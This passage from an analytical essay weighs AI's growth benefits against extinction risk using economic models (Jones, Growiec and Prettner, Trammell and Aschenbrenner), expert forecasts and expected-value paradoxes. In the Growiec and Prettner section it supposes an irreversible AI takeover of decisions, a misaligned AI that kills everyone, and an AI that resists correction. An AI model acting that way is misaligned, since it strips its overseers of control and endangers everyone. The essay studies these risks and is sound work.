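At θ = 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so it doesn't reach 10 until consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and involves a one-in-three chance of extinction. At θ = 2, v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years at a total risk of 4 per cent. At θ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the planner never switches the AI on at any of these values of θ, because g/δ is then 5 and a year of life is already worth 6. Jones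 calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the 40 years are not a forecast, but the model does show how abruptly the planner's decision can change with θ and the yearly risk.

The assumption that growth stops when the AI stops running also favours running it for longer. If consumption instead keeps growing by 2 per cent a year afterwards, and the planner discounts at 1 per cent, extinction destroys a more valuable future. Adding these assumptions to Jones's formula cuts the best run at θ = 1 from 40 years to 20, and the total risk from 33 to 18 per cent. At a discount rate of 0.5 per cent, the best run is zero.

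### Longer lives as well as higher incomes

In Jones's second model the choice is permanent. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. With AI it grows by 10 per cent, after a single risk of extinction at the start. The planner adopts AI if that risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI)

Jones also tries two more generous assumptions. In one, AI makes consumption infinite immediately. In the other, growth is 10 per cent and AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. The table shows the highest risk the planner would accept.

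| θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When θ is 2 or 3, lower mortality is worth far more than infinite wealth. The planner discounts the future at 1 per cent a year (after allowing for births) and loses another 1 per cent to deaths, so the combined rate is 2 per cent. A constant stream of one unit a year is worth 1/0.02 = 50 units at that rate. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate to 1.5 per cent and raises the stream's value to about 67. The planner could accept a one-in-four chance of losing all of it and still expect 50. So most of the 29 per cent comes from longer lives, and very little from faster growth. Jones describes mortality and existential risk as "in the same units", so the ceiling on utility from consumption does not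 limit the gain.

But part of that gain comes from additional people. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. This matters most to a patient planner. When Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1 to −0.45 per cent, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption at θ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if mortality stays the same. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent. Many people who care about the distant future would be surprised that this commits them to accepting a nine-in-ten chance of extinction. Someone who sees no value in a larger population could reject that result and keep the rest of the model.

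Jones's second model can also supply values for the illustrative table of three policies. Suppose Delay means waiting five years. Catastrophe at the start still scores 0 and early flourishing 100, and the success rates are still 0.60 for Proceed and 0.75 for Delay. A failed launch after a delay scores a little above zero, because people have lived through the five years before it.

| Valuation | Continued world | Late flourishing | EV of Proceed | EV of Delay | EV of Forgo |
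|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 3 | 89 | 60 | 67 | 3 |
| Consumption, θ = 1 | 64 | 97 | 60 | 74 | 64 |
| Consumption, θ = 2 | 95 | 99 | 60 | 76 | 95 |
| Consumption, θ = 2, half the death rate | 71 | 97 | 60 | 74 | 71 |

Jones does not calculate these scores, and the success rates remain illustrative. Forgo changes from a hopeless option to clearly the best one when the planner counts consumption with θ = 2, because people also get richer without superintelligence and can reach most of the available utility. A five-year wait loses less value than it does when the planner counts only the years of living people. At θ = 2, the wait lowers the value of flourishing by less than one point, so even a small improvement in safety would justify it.

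### Aligned AI against no AI takeover

Growiec and Prettner study a larger jump in growth. They argue that growth can explode only if AI also takes over the important decisions, since slow human decision-making would otherwise hold the economy back. They call this an AI takeover and expect it to be irreversible. At that moment, the planner chooses between modest growth with people in charge and very fast growth with AI in charge, at the risk that the AI's goals are incompatible with human survival.

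Without a takeover, consumption grows from its present level C0 at a yearly rate g of 1.75 per cent, and AI poses no risk of extinction. With an aligned AI, whose goals match human well-being, growth might be 30 per cent. At θ = 1.5 the welfare integral comes to

W = 2 × [1/ρ − C0^(−0.5) / (ρ + 0.5g)]

The first part, 2/ρ, is the value of living at the utility ceiling forever, and the second is the shortfall while people are below it. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the first part is 66.67. If C0 is 47,000 times subsistence, a figure that reproduces the published results, welfare is 66.43 without a takeover and 66.62 with an aligned AI, so fast growth adds less than 0.2.

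A misaligned AI kills everyone at once and scores zero. If p is the probability of misalignment, the planner is indifferent when

(1 − p) × 66.62 = 66.43

which gives p = 0.28 per cent. With the same discount and growth rates, the tolerable risk is about 45 per cent at θ = 1 and 0.001 per cent at θ = 2. The text beside the results gives 0.0028 per cent for θ = 1.5, but that is a slip. The table has 0.0028 as a proportion, which is 0.28 per cent, and Growiec and Prettner use the correct figure in their discussion. (At θ = 0.7 some of the totals are infinite and the comparison breaks down.)

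Disagreement about how fast AI could make the economy grow matters a lot at θ = 1, where raising the growth rate with AI from 5 to 40 per cent increases the tolerable risk from 9 to 53 per cent. At θ = 1.5, the same change increases it only from about 0.11 to 0.30 per cent. The formula gives just 0.36 per cent even if consumption became infinite on the first day.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table supports this at θ = 1, but at θ = 1.5 and 30 per cent growth, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 0.2 per cent reduces the tolerable risk from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. When utility has a ceiling, a patient planner can rely on ordinary growth, which eventually brings people almost as close to the ceiling as faster growth would.

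They also consider later extinction. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept an AI takeover that made extinction certain at a known date only if that date were at least 196 years away. This is nearly the same as the previous finding. At a 3 per cent discount rate, everything after year 196 makes up about 0.28 per cent of the total value of the future, so losing it for certain is about as bad as a 0.28 per cent risk of losing everything now.

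An AI could cause a delayed catastrophe if it starts out with good goals but resists correction when circumstances change. The planner tolerates a probability of about 1.2 per cent that this causes extinction after 50 years, provided that the risk of immediate extinction is only 0.003 per cent. In another version, the yearly risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption. At θ = 1.5, the planner then rejects the takeover unless the effect of consumption on that risk is almost exactly zero.

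Even at θ = 1, where utility has no ceiling, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption in every future year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less severe than it sounds, because consumption in the model grows by 30 per cent a year, and people living on an eighth of it would be back at its starting level after about seven years. Growiec and Prettner conclude that society spends far too little on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, examines the spending question with a separate model.

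### Where utility is zero

The 0.28 per cent figure depends on C0 as well as on θ. Growiec and Prettner describe C0 as today's consumption relative to a subsistence minimum. But their value of 47,000 looks much more like a yearly amount in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year, far too little to live on. With such a low zero point, people today are already very close to the utility ceiling, so growth can add almost nothing.

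The formula gives very different answers for other starting values. In the second column of results below, consumption is 100 times the zero point. In the third, the zero point is set so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes. Only the first column matches published results.

| θ | C0 = 47,000 | C0 = 100 | Life-year worth 6 years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 59% |
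| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 8% |

A starting value of 47,000 also puts an implausibly high value on human life. At θ = 1.5, a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, or 17 million dollars if consumption is 40,000 dollars a year. At θ = 2, it would be worth 47,000 years of consumption. American regulators and consumers do not act as if a year of life were worth nearly that much.

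This undermines the claim that the planner would reject superintelligence unless it were "almost" completely safe. Growiec and Prettner quote estimates of 10 to 25 per cent from leaders of AI companies for the probability of doom. A limit of 0.28 per cent is far below that range, while 16 per cent falls inside it, so the zero point can determine whether the planner agrees with a company that builds the system. A weaker conclusion still holds, because with θ at 1.5 or 2 every limit in the table is below the 25 per cent risk of Delay and the 40 per cent risk of Proceed in the illustrative example. The case for spending on safety also holds, since removing a 10 per cent risk is still worth 80 per cent of consumption at θ = 1 with Jones's value of a life-year.

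Choosing θ is difficult too. Economists estimate it from ordinary financial decisions, which don't involve a risk of extinction. In these models θ also determines how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time, though someone might accept that variation and still refuse to gamble with everyone's life. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this and call the use of such preferences for existential risk "uncharted territory". They add that the people who make the decisions, such as political leaders and heads of AI companies, may be much less risk-averse than the public.

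### When standing still is dangerous

In the main calculations of Jones and of Growiec and Prettner, a world that forgoes AI never goes extinct. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drop that assumption. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends on how advanced technology is, so faster growth means less time at each dangerous level. For example, a stage that lasts 100 years with a risk of 0.2 per cent a year has a total risk of about 18 per cent. Doubling the speed of progress shortens the stage to 50 years and reduces the total risk to about 10 per cent. Stopping progress at a dangerous level would make catastrophe certain eventually, because the yearly risk would continue forever.

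This helps only if technology eventually leads to a safer world. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to, because richer societies buy more safety. Early on, people are poor and new technology brings large gains, so they accept its risks. Later, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so they accept less risk. The yearly risk therefore rises and then falls, which they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar idea about pollution and economic development. This pattern requires utility with enough curvature, so the assumption that makes Jones's planner cautious about AI can also make growth safer in the long run.

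They note that this argument assumes everything speeds up together, including protective technologies such as vaccines. If dangerous technology accelerates while safeguards arrive on a fixed timetable, faster progress can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. The argument also concerns the danger of living with a technology. If the danger lies in developing it, developing it sooner does not change the risk, but choosing not to develop it does. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

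Growiec and Prettner say that AI could raise other extinction risks as well as lower them, and that those risks are orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from AI itself. But small risks can still matter a great deal when utility has an upper limit. Suppose a world without AI has a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and aligned AI would remove it. Including this in their formula at θ = 1.5 raises the tolerable risk from AI from 0.28 to 3.5 per cent. Removing that small yearly risk is therefore worth more than infinite wealth, for the same reason that lower mortality mattered so much in Jones's model. For a given proposal, much depends on whether superintelligence would protect people from pandemics and nuclear war, and whether more limited technology could do the same.

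Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction between the two kinds of danger to proposals for slowing AI. Operating a model is risky for as long as it runs, while the risk of training a stronger one depends on how far capability advances. Slowing down therefore adds months of the first risk and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the time for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company puts all its computing power into safety before following the usual development path. If research productivity is near the minimum this plan needs to stay within set limits on both monthly risk and delay, the probability of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of AI services. The inputs are judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements. Gan reports the risk and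 the lost services separately, so calculating a single expected value still requires choosing a θ and a zero point.

### Waiting when harm is irreversible

A slowdown can also be valuable because people learn during it. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study technologies with both large benefits and large harms. According to Jones's summary of their result, delaying adoption can be best if the harms are partly irreversible.

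Suppose a technology is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year or a harm of 8 a year for ten years, and people learn which after the first year. If they can undo the adoption, starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 8 = 46, because they stop after one bad year. Waiting a year and adopting only if the technology proves beneficial is worth 0.5 × 90 = 45, so they should start now. If adoption is permanent, starting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 80 = 10, so waiting is much better because it is still worth 45.

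Extinction is the extreme case of irreversible harm, but the example also assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone has adopted the technology. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most about safety from the finished system, delaying its construction gives up much of that information, but delaying its deployment once it is built does not.

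## Averaging over uncertain probabilities and parameters

Nobody knows what risk of extinction, speed of safety research or value of θ to put into these models, and the best policy can change with any of them. Once five or six inputs are uncertain, there are too many combinations to work through by hand, so analysts often use Monte Carlo simulation. They choose a range for each uncertain input and decide how likely each value in the range is. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The results show the average and how widely the answer can vary.

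Running the model once with the average of each input is quicker but can give the wrong answer. In Bostrom's timing model, suppose the starting risk is 50 per cent and λ, the speed of safety progress, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2. After ten years, the risk is either still 50 per cent or down to about 7 per cent, so the average is about 28 per cent. Using the average λ of 0.1 gives about 18 per cent, which understates the risk by about 10 percentage points.

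The illustrative table doesn't have this problem, because expected values are linear in the probabilities. Suppose the planner can't tell which of two sets of probabilities is right. In one, S2 has probability 0.35 and S4 has zero, so Delay beats Proceed by 76.5 to 50. In the other, S2 has 0.15 and S4 has 0.20, so Proceed beats Delay by 70 to 58.5. If the two sets are equally likely, Delay averages 67.5 and Proceed 60, as in the original table. Delay has the higher average because its 26.5-point lead under the first set is larger than Proceed's 11.5-point lead under the second. A planner who could learn which set is right before choosing would average 73.25, so that knowledge is worth up to 5.75 points.

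### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much of their income people should give up to make it safer. At the usual American value of $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Jones also notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent.

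These sums leave out whether the money would work. In the full model, people spend a share x of GDP each year for T years and then face a single risk of extinction:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ0 + φ × δ0 × e^(−αx)

Here δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ (phi) is the fraction of it that spending could ever remove, and α (alpha) is how effective the spending is. To set α, Jones asks what fraction ξ (xi) of the removable risk would disappear if people spent one whole year's GDP on it, which gives α = −T × ln(1 − ξ). The best share then satisfies

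e^(αx) = α × φ × δ0 × V × (1 − x)²

where V is the value of a person's remaining life when the danger arrives, measured in years of consumption. The last factor comes from setting θ at 2, so that each further sacrifice hurts more. The simulation treats every value in these ranges as equally likely:

| Input | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Fraction of the risk that spending can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
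| Fraction of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of remaining life today, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

At the central values, α is 6.93. V is about 122, because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and Jones discounts the future at 1 per cent a year. The right-hand side is then 4.23 × (1 − x)², and the two sides are equal when x is 15.8 per cent. Spending that much lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

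Jones then solves the formula for 10 million random draws. He also runs two variants. One gives some weight to future people, which triples the value of avoiding extinction, and the other raises the top of the risk range from 2 to 10 per cent.

| Version | Average of the best shares | Draws where the best share is zero | Draws where it is at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
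| Some weight on future people | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk between 0 and 10% | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

The best share is zero when the risk is very low or when even the first dollar buys too little safety. With so many draws, random error in these figures is at most a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the ranges are Jones's judgements, and changing just one of them raises the average from 8.1 to 20.7 per cent.

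### The average of the best policies

The figure of 8.1 per cent is an average of 10 million answers, each of which is right for a planner who already knows the risk and how well spending works. A real planner has to choose one share without knowing either, so the average is not the share that people should spend, although it appears as "optimal spending" in an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school.

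The best level of spending under uncertainty can differ from the average of the best levels for each possible case. Suppose the marginal benefit of spending, meaning the benefit of spending a little more, is A × e^(−10x), where x is the share spent, and the marginal cost is always 1. A planner who knows that A is 5 should spend until 5 × e^(−10x) = 1, which happens at 16.1 per cent. A planner who knows that A is 0 should spend nothing. If the two values are equally likely, these shares average 8.0 per cent. But a planner who must choose before learning A should use the average marginal benefit, 2.5 × e^(−10x), and spend 9.2 per cent.

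The average of the best shares can also be too high. If A is either 1.5 or 0, the best shares are 4.1 per cent and zero, which average 2.0 per cent. But the planner's average marginal benefit starts at 0.75, below the cost of the first dollar, so the right choice is to spend nothing. Spending 2 per cent would bring an expected benefit worth only about 1.4 per cent.

The same distinction applies to Jones's model. Under his formula and ranges, the single share with the highest expected welfare is about 10.6 per cent, so this is the best share for someone who has to choose under Jones's uncertainty. The average of the best shares is 8.1 per cent, and the best share if every input has its central value is 15.8 per cent.

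### What ten years of spending costs

All three figures are probably much too high, because the model's units appear to be inconsistent. The spending lasts for T years, but the formula compares its benefit with the loss of only one year's consumption. The published results are enough to check this. Giving up 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income, or 134,000 dollars a person. The spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life.

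Counting every year of spending means dividing the right-hand side of the formula by T. At the central values, that side then starts at 0.42 instead of 4.23, so the first dollar isn't worth spending and the best share is zero. Recalculating with Jones's ranges gives a best share of zero in roughly 85 per cent of cases instead of a third. With the other inputs at their central values, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4 per cent, and the best share is about 8 per cent of GDP at a risk of 5 per cent. Jones's case for large spending can therefore hold only if the risk is higher than the 1 per cent he assumes. Jones used the same formula and figures in slides from August 2025.

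The value of life is uncertain too. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, compares the model with US spending on protection from asteroids. She estimates that spending about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million people, that implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years from now. Even in Jones's original formula, that value would reduce the best share to zero at his central risk.

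Chevalier still thinks society should invest significantly in AI safety. Her figure reflects what governments have been willing to pay, which may be too little. One possible reason is that the public finds very small probabilities hard to judge. Another is that countries can free-ride on safety that others pay for. Jones's model has a single decision-maker who receives the whole benefit, whereas a national government receives only part of it.

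### Where the probabilities come from

The best-known estimate of the risk comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. A planner who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because expected values depend on average probabilities. Using the mean instead of the median more than triples the estimated risk, mostly because of the high answers from the most worried respondents.

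Estimates vary greatly depending on who answers. An audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 per cent on an adapted version of the question, but they had chosen to attend. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports AI systems' answers to the researchers' question. Language models learn from human writing, so this is hardly an independent estimate.

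The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent forecasts, which its panel made in May and June 2026. The panel includes AI experts and superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars. It estimated the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 per cent by 2030, 1 per cent by 2050 and 2 per cent by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Many such catastrophes would leave most people alive, so these numbers can't be used directly in the catastrophe cells of the illustrative table.

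The wording of a question can also change what a number means. An earlier report from the panel presented the answers to one question as the probabilities of different scenarios of AI progress, but readers noticed that the question had asked respondents how many panellists would later choose each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

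### Estimates that depend on the policy

To compare policies, a planner needs an estimate of the risk under each one, because a single overall estimate already includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 10 per cent without regulation and 2 per cent with it, and is 90 per cent sure that regulation is coming. The expert's overall estimate is then 2.8 per cent. If a government took this low estimate as a reason not to regulate, the risk would be 10 per cent.

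The panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress look closer to what is needed, but they don't measure the effect of deliberately slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be hard to develop, in which case careless developers would find it hard too. If progress is slow because one country holds back, its rivals may catch up, as in S4. The difference between 2 and 10 per cent could therefore overstate or understate what a deliberate delay would achieve.

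*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to comparing policies. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks, first assuming business as usual and then assuming "pragmatic mitigations". They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic result by 2030 under business as usual, but only five with the mitigations. However, "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, far short of extinction, and the experts did not rate a pause or a ban. No one has yet published estimates for anything like Proceed, Delay and Forgo. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that forecasters ask more conditional questions of this sort, because decision-makers can learn little from a bare probability about what their choices would change.

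### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI, because nobody can justify them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases like human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of small ones and the physics of collisions, but no comparable theory exists for technology and politics, so forecasters are left with personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25 and 12 per cent, with a median of 3 per cent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38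 per cent, and months of argument changed few minds.

A good track record does little to show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is equally good but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second overstates every risk below 1 per cent, sometimes enormously. Yet with a standard scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that real estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field. They also think a government needs reasons it can explain to the public before restricting what people may do.

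The example of the two forecasters is convincing for risks well below 1 per cent. It is less convincing when someone says 40 per cent and the truth is 10, because an error of that size would soon show up in ordinary forecasts. The lack of similar past cases is a problem at every level of risk, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to superintelligence.

One reader replied that the uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and it's hard to see how they can know this if the risk is so difficult to estimate. They place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, which is a reasonable principle for a free society but gives no evidence that the risk is small. People who decline to name a probability still take a position on it when they choose a policy. On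 valuation A, anyone who chooses Proceed over Forgo by expected value is acting as if the chance of catastrophe is below 60 per cent.

Another reader thought the problem was more fundamental, because there is no clear baseline. Forecasters can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making them useful, so "AI development without safety work" is not a realistic policy. The lack of a baseline is a stronger objection to giving a single number for the risk from AI than to comparing policies that specify what developers and governments would do.

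Narayanan and Kapoor also compare expected-value arguments about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny probability decisive. Shulman and Thornley avoid relying on enormous values in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, where they argue that an ordinary cost-benefit test, with no special weight on the far future, justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. But an ordinary test still needs a probability. In the corrected version of Jones's formula, spending is worthwhile above a risk of about 2.4 per cent. This threshold lies between the superforecasters' median and the AI experts', even before adjusting for time horizons, since Jones's danger arrives within about a decade and theirs by 2100. The two groups therefore disagree by enough to change whether any spending is worthwhile.

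The economist Danial Lashkari raises similar doubts about the surveys in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari, 2023; the slides carry that date but discuss the 2025 paper). He praises Jones for not abandoning an important problem for lack of data, but suggests that a planner could consider a set of probabilities and prepare for the worst of them instead of averaging. Sarma and colleagues would use forecasts mainly to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. But they insist that such policies should also be helpful if the risk is negligible, which would rule out a costly ban.

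### Futures nobody has listed

One of the panel's questions in 2026 was when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The forecasters had thought carefully about government restrictions, but the question didn't cover this important one because both models were already public.

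The illustrative table leaves out some futures that are easy to name. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and the concentration of economic and political power, which could be disastrous without killing anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies become authoritarian by 2040. Futures like these should have their own columns, because an analyst can say something about how each policy would affect them.

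The analyst can account for unlisted futures by adding a column called "something else". If this column has a probability of 0.10, the analyst multiplies the other columns' probabilities by 0.9. The listed futures then contribute 60.75 points to Delay and 54 to Proceed. Delay stays ahead if the unlisted futures are equally good under both policies. Proceed would move ahead only if the unlisted futures were, on average, more than 67.5 points better under Proceed than under Delay.

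An analyst can therefore use a catch-all to work out how large a surprise would change the decision. If every outcome's value lies between 0 and 100, a catch-all with a probability below about 7 per cent can't reverse the order of Delay and Proceed. But those limits may not hold, because some unlisted futures might be far worse than extinction or far better than anything the analyst means by flourishing. If the catch-all has a probability of 1 per cent, a difference of about 740 points between its values under the two policies would be enough to reverse the order.

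Researchers can't derive the probability of a catch-all scenario, or the values to use in it, from the scenario itself. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. Evidence doesn't help much either. Researchers can revise the probability of S2 by asking how likely a safety test would be to fail if S2 were true, but they can't ask this about a future nobody has described.

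There can still be reasons to think one policy copes better with surprises. Sarma and colleagues stress the ability to adapt to developments that nobody anticipated. Adaptability favours Delay, because a government can cut a delay short but may be unable to undo a launch, provided the government notices the surprise in time and the delay hasn't become permanent.

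## When expected values are infinite or undefined

The illustrative table has only four futures and gives each outcome a finite value, so every expected value in it is finite. A fuller model may need infinitely many outcomes, since nobody knows of a limit on how long humanity could last or how good life could become. An infinite list of outcomes has a finite expected value only if the probability-weighted values add up to the same finite number in any order. To check this, the analyst can total these weighted values separately for good and bad outcomes. If both totals are finite, the expected value is the good total minus the bad one. If only the good total is infinite, the expected value is infinite. If both are infinite, the expected value is undefined.

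### Two coin games

The standard example of an infinite expected value is a game that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in 1713, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the modern version, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2^n dollars, where n is the number of flips. The chance of needing exactly n flips is 1/2^n, so each possible prize adds 1/2^n × 2^n = 1 dollar to the expected value. There is no limit to the number of possible prizes, so the expected value is infinite. A player who maximises expected dollars should therefore pay any price to play, even though the chance of winning 4 dollars or less is 75 per cent.

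No real bank could pay the largest prizes. If the prize can't exceed 2^30 dollars, about a billion, the first 30 prizes add 1 dollar each and all the longer sequences together add 1 more, so the game is worth 31 dollars. But the expected value is infinite again if the player thinks there is any chance that the offer is genuine, because one-billionth of an infinite value is still infinite. The philosopher James Joyce also points out that the uncapped game is worth more than any prize it can pay, so whatever the player wins, swapping the winnings for another turn would look like an improvement.

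Nover and Hájek, in *Vexing expectations*, changed the prizes to create a game with no expected value. In their Pasadena game, the player wins 2^n/n dollars if n is odd and pays 2^n/n dollars if n is even. Adding the outcomes in order of the number of flips gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69

Taking the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain, gives

(1 − 1/2) − 1/4 + (1/3 − 1/6) − 1/8 + … = 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + … = ½ ln 2, or about 0.35

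Each term on the right is half the matching term in the first sum, so the total is half as large. Adding the terms in other orders can give different totals. We can reach a total of 100, for example, by adding gains until the total passes 100, then adding losses until it drops below 100, and repeating. There are always enough gains and losses left to continue, because each group adds up to infinity in size on its own.

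Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on cards that someone drops and picks up in a different order. They argue that the game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't change either. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) replies that decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and that the problem is that it gives several conflicting verdicts. Kenny Easwaran defends 0.69 as the game's value because a player who commits in advance to enough rounds will almost certainly average close to that amount per round. This is useful to a gambler who can play many times, but a government can't average over many rounds if it can launch superintelligence only once.

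In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover report a proof by Terrence Fine that the usual axioms of rational choice allow any finite values for these games. The axioms even allow someone to value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game, which pays a dollar more on every sequence of flips.

### Infinite welfare in a model of AI

In the model that Growiec and Prettner use to weigh faster growth against extinction, the infinite sum runs over years instead of coin flips. Consumption after t years is C0 × e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. When θ is below 1, the part of yearly utility that grows is proportional to e^((1−θ)gt), while discounting at the rate ρ multiplies each year by e^(−ρt). The product is

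e^(−(ρ − (1−θ)g)t)

which shrinks over time only if ρ is greater than (1 − θ)g. If it doesn't shrink, each century adds at least as much as the one before, and total welfare is infinite. If it does, the total is

W = [C0^(1−θ) / (ρ − (1−θ)g) − 1/ρ] / (1−θ)

At θ = 0.7, the discount rate must be above 0.525 per cent if growth without AI is 1.75 per cent, and higher if growth is faster. The table shows the highest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept. "TAI" (transformative AI) means that the planner builds it at any risk short of certainty.

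| Growth with AI | Discount rate must exceed | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | not defined | TAI | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | 3% | not defined | TAI | TAI | 56% |
| 20% | 6% | not defined | TAI | TAI | TAI |

In the column for 0.2 per cent, welfare is infinite with and without AI, so the model can't compare the two. In the "TAI" cells, welfare is infinite only with AI, so even a tiny chance of survival makes AI the better choice. Tolerable risk rises steadily with AI growth. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the formula gives a tolerable risk of 40 per cent when AI growth is 5 per cent, 88 per cent when it is 9 per cent, and 98.8 per cent when it is 9.9 per cent, and at 10 per cent any risk short of certain extinction is tolerable.

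A small change in the discount rate can also reverse the planner's decision. With AI growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 1 per cent, the planner would accept AI even if it were certain to kill everyone after 36 years. With a discount rate of 0.2 per cent, the planner would refuse AI even if extinction were a billion years away, because at that rate the world without AI has infinite welfare and any world that ends has a finite amount.

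### Ceilings, discounting and time limits

When θ is above 1, each year's utility has a ceiling, so any positive discount rate makes total welfare finite. Without discounting, an endless series of good years still adds up to infinite welfare. To rule out the problem completely, the ceiling has to apply to the value of the whole future.

A concave utility function with no upper limit doesn't rule out the St Petersburg paradox either. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér valued money at its square root, which gives a fair price of about 2.9 coins for a version of the game with prizes half as large. But larger prizes restore the paradox. If utility is the square root of money, prizes of 4^n give the old utilities of 2^n, and if utility is the logarithm, prizes of e^(2^n) do the same. An upper limit on utility prevents the paradox however large the prizes are. Ruling out the Pasadena game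 requires a lower limit as well, since its losses are also unbounded.

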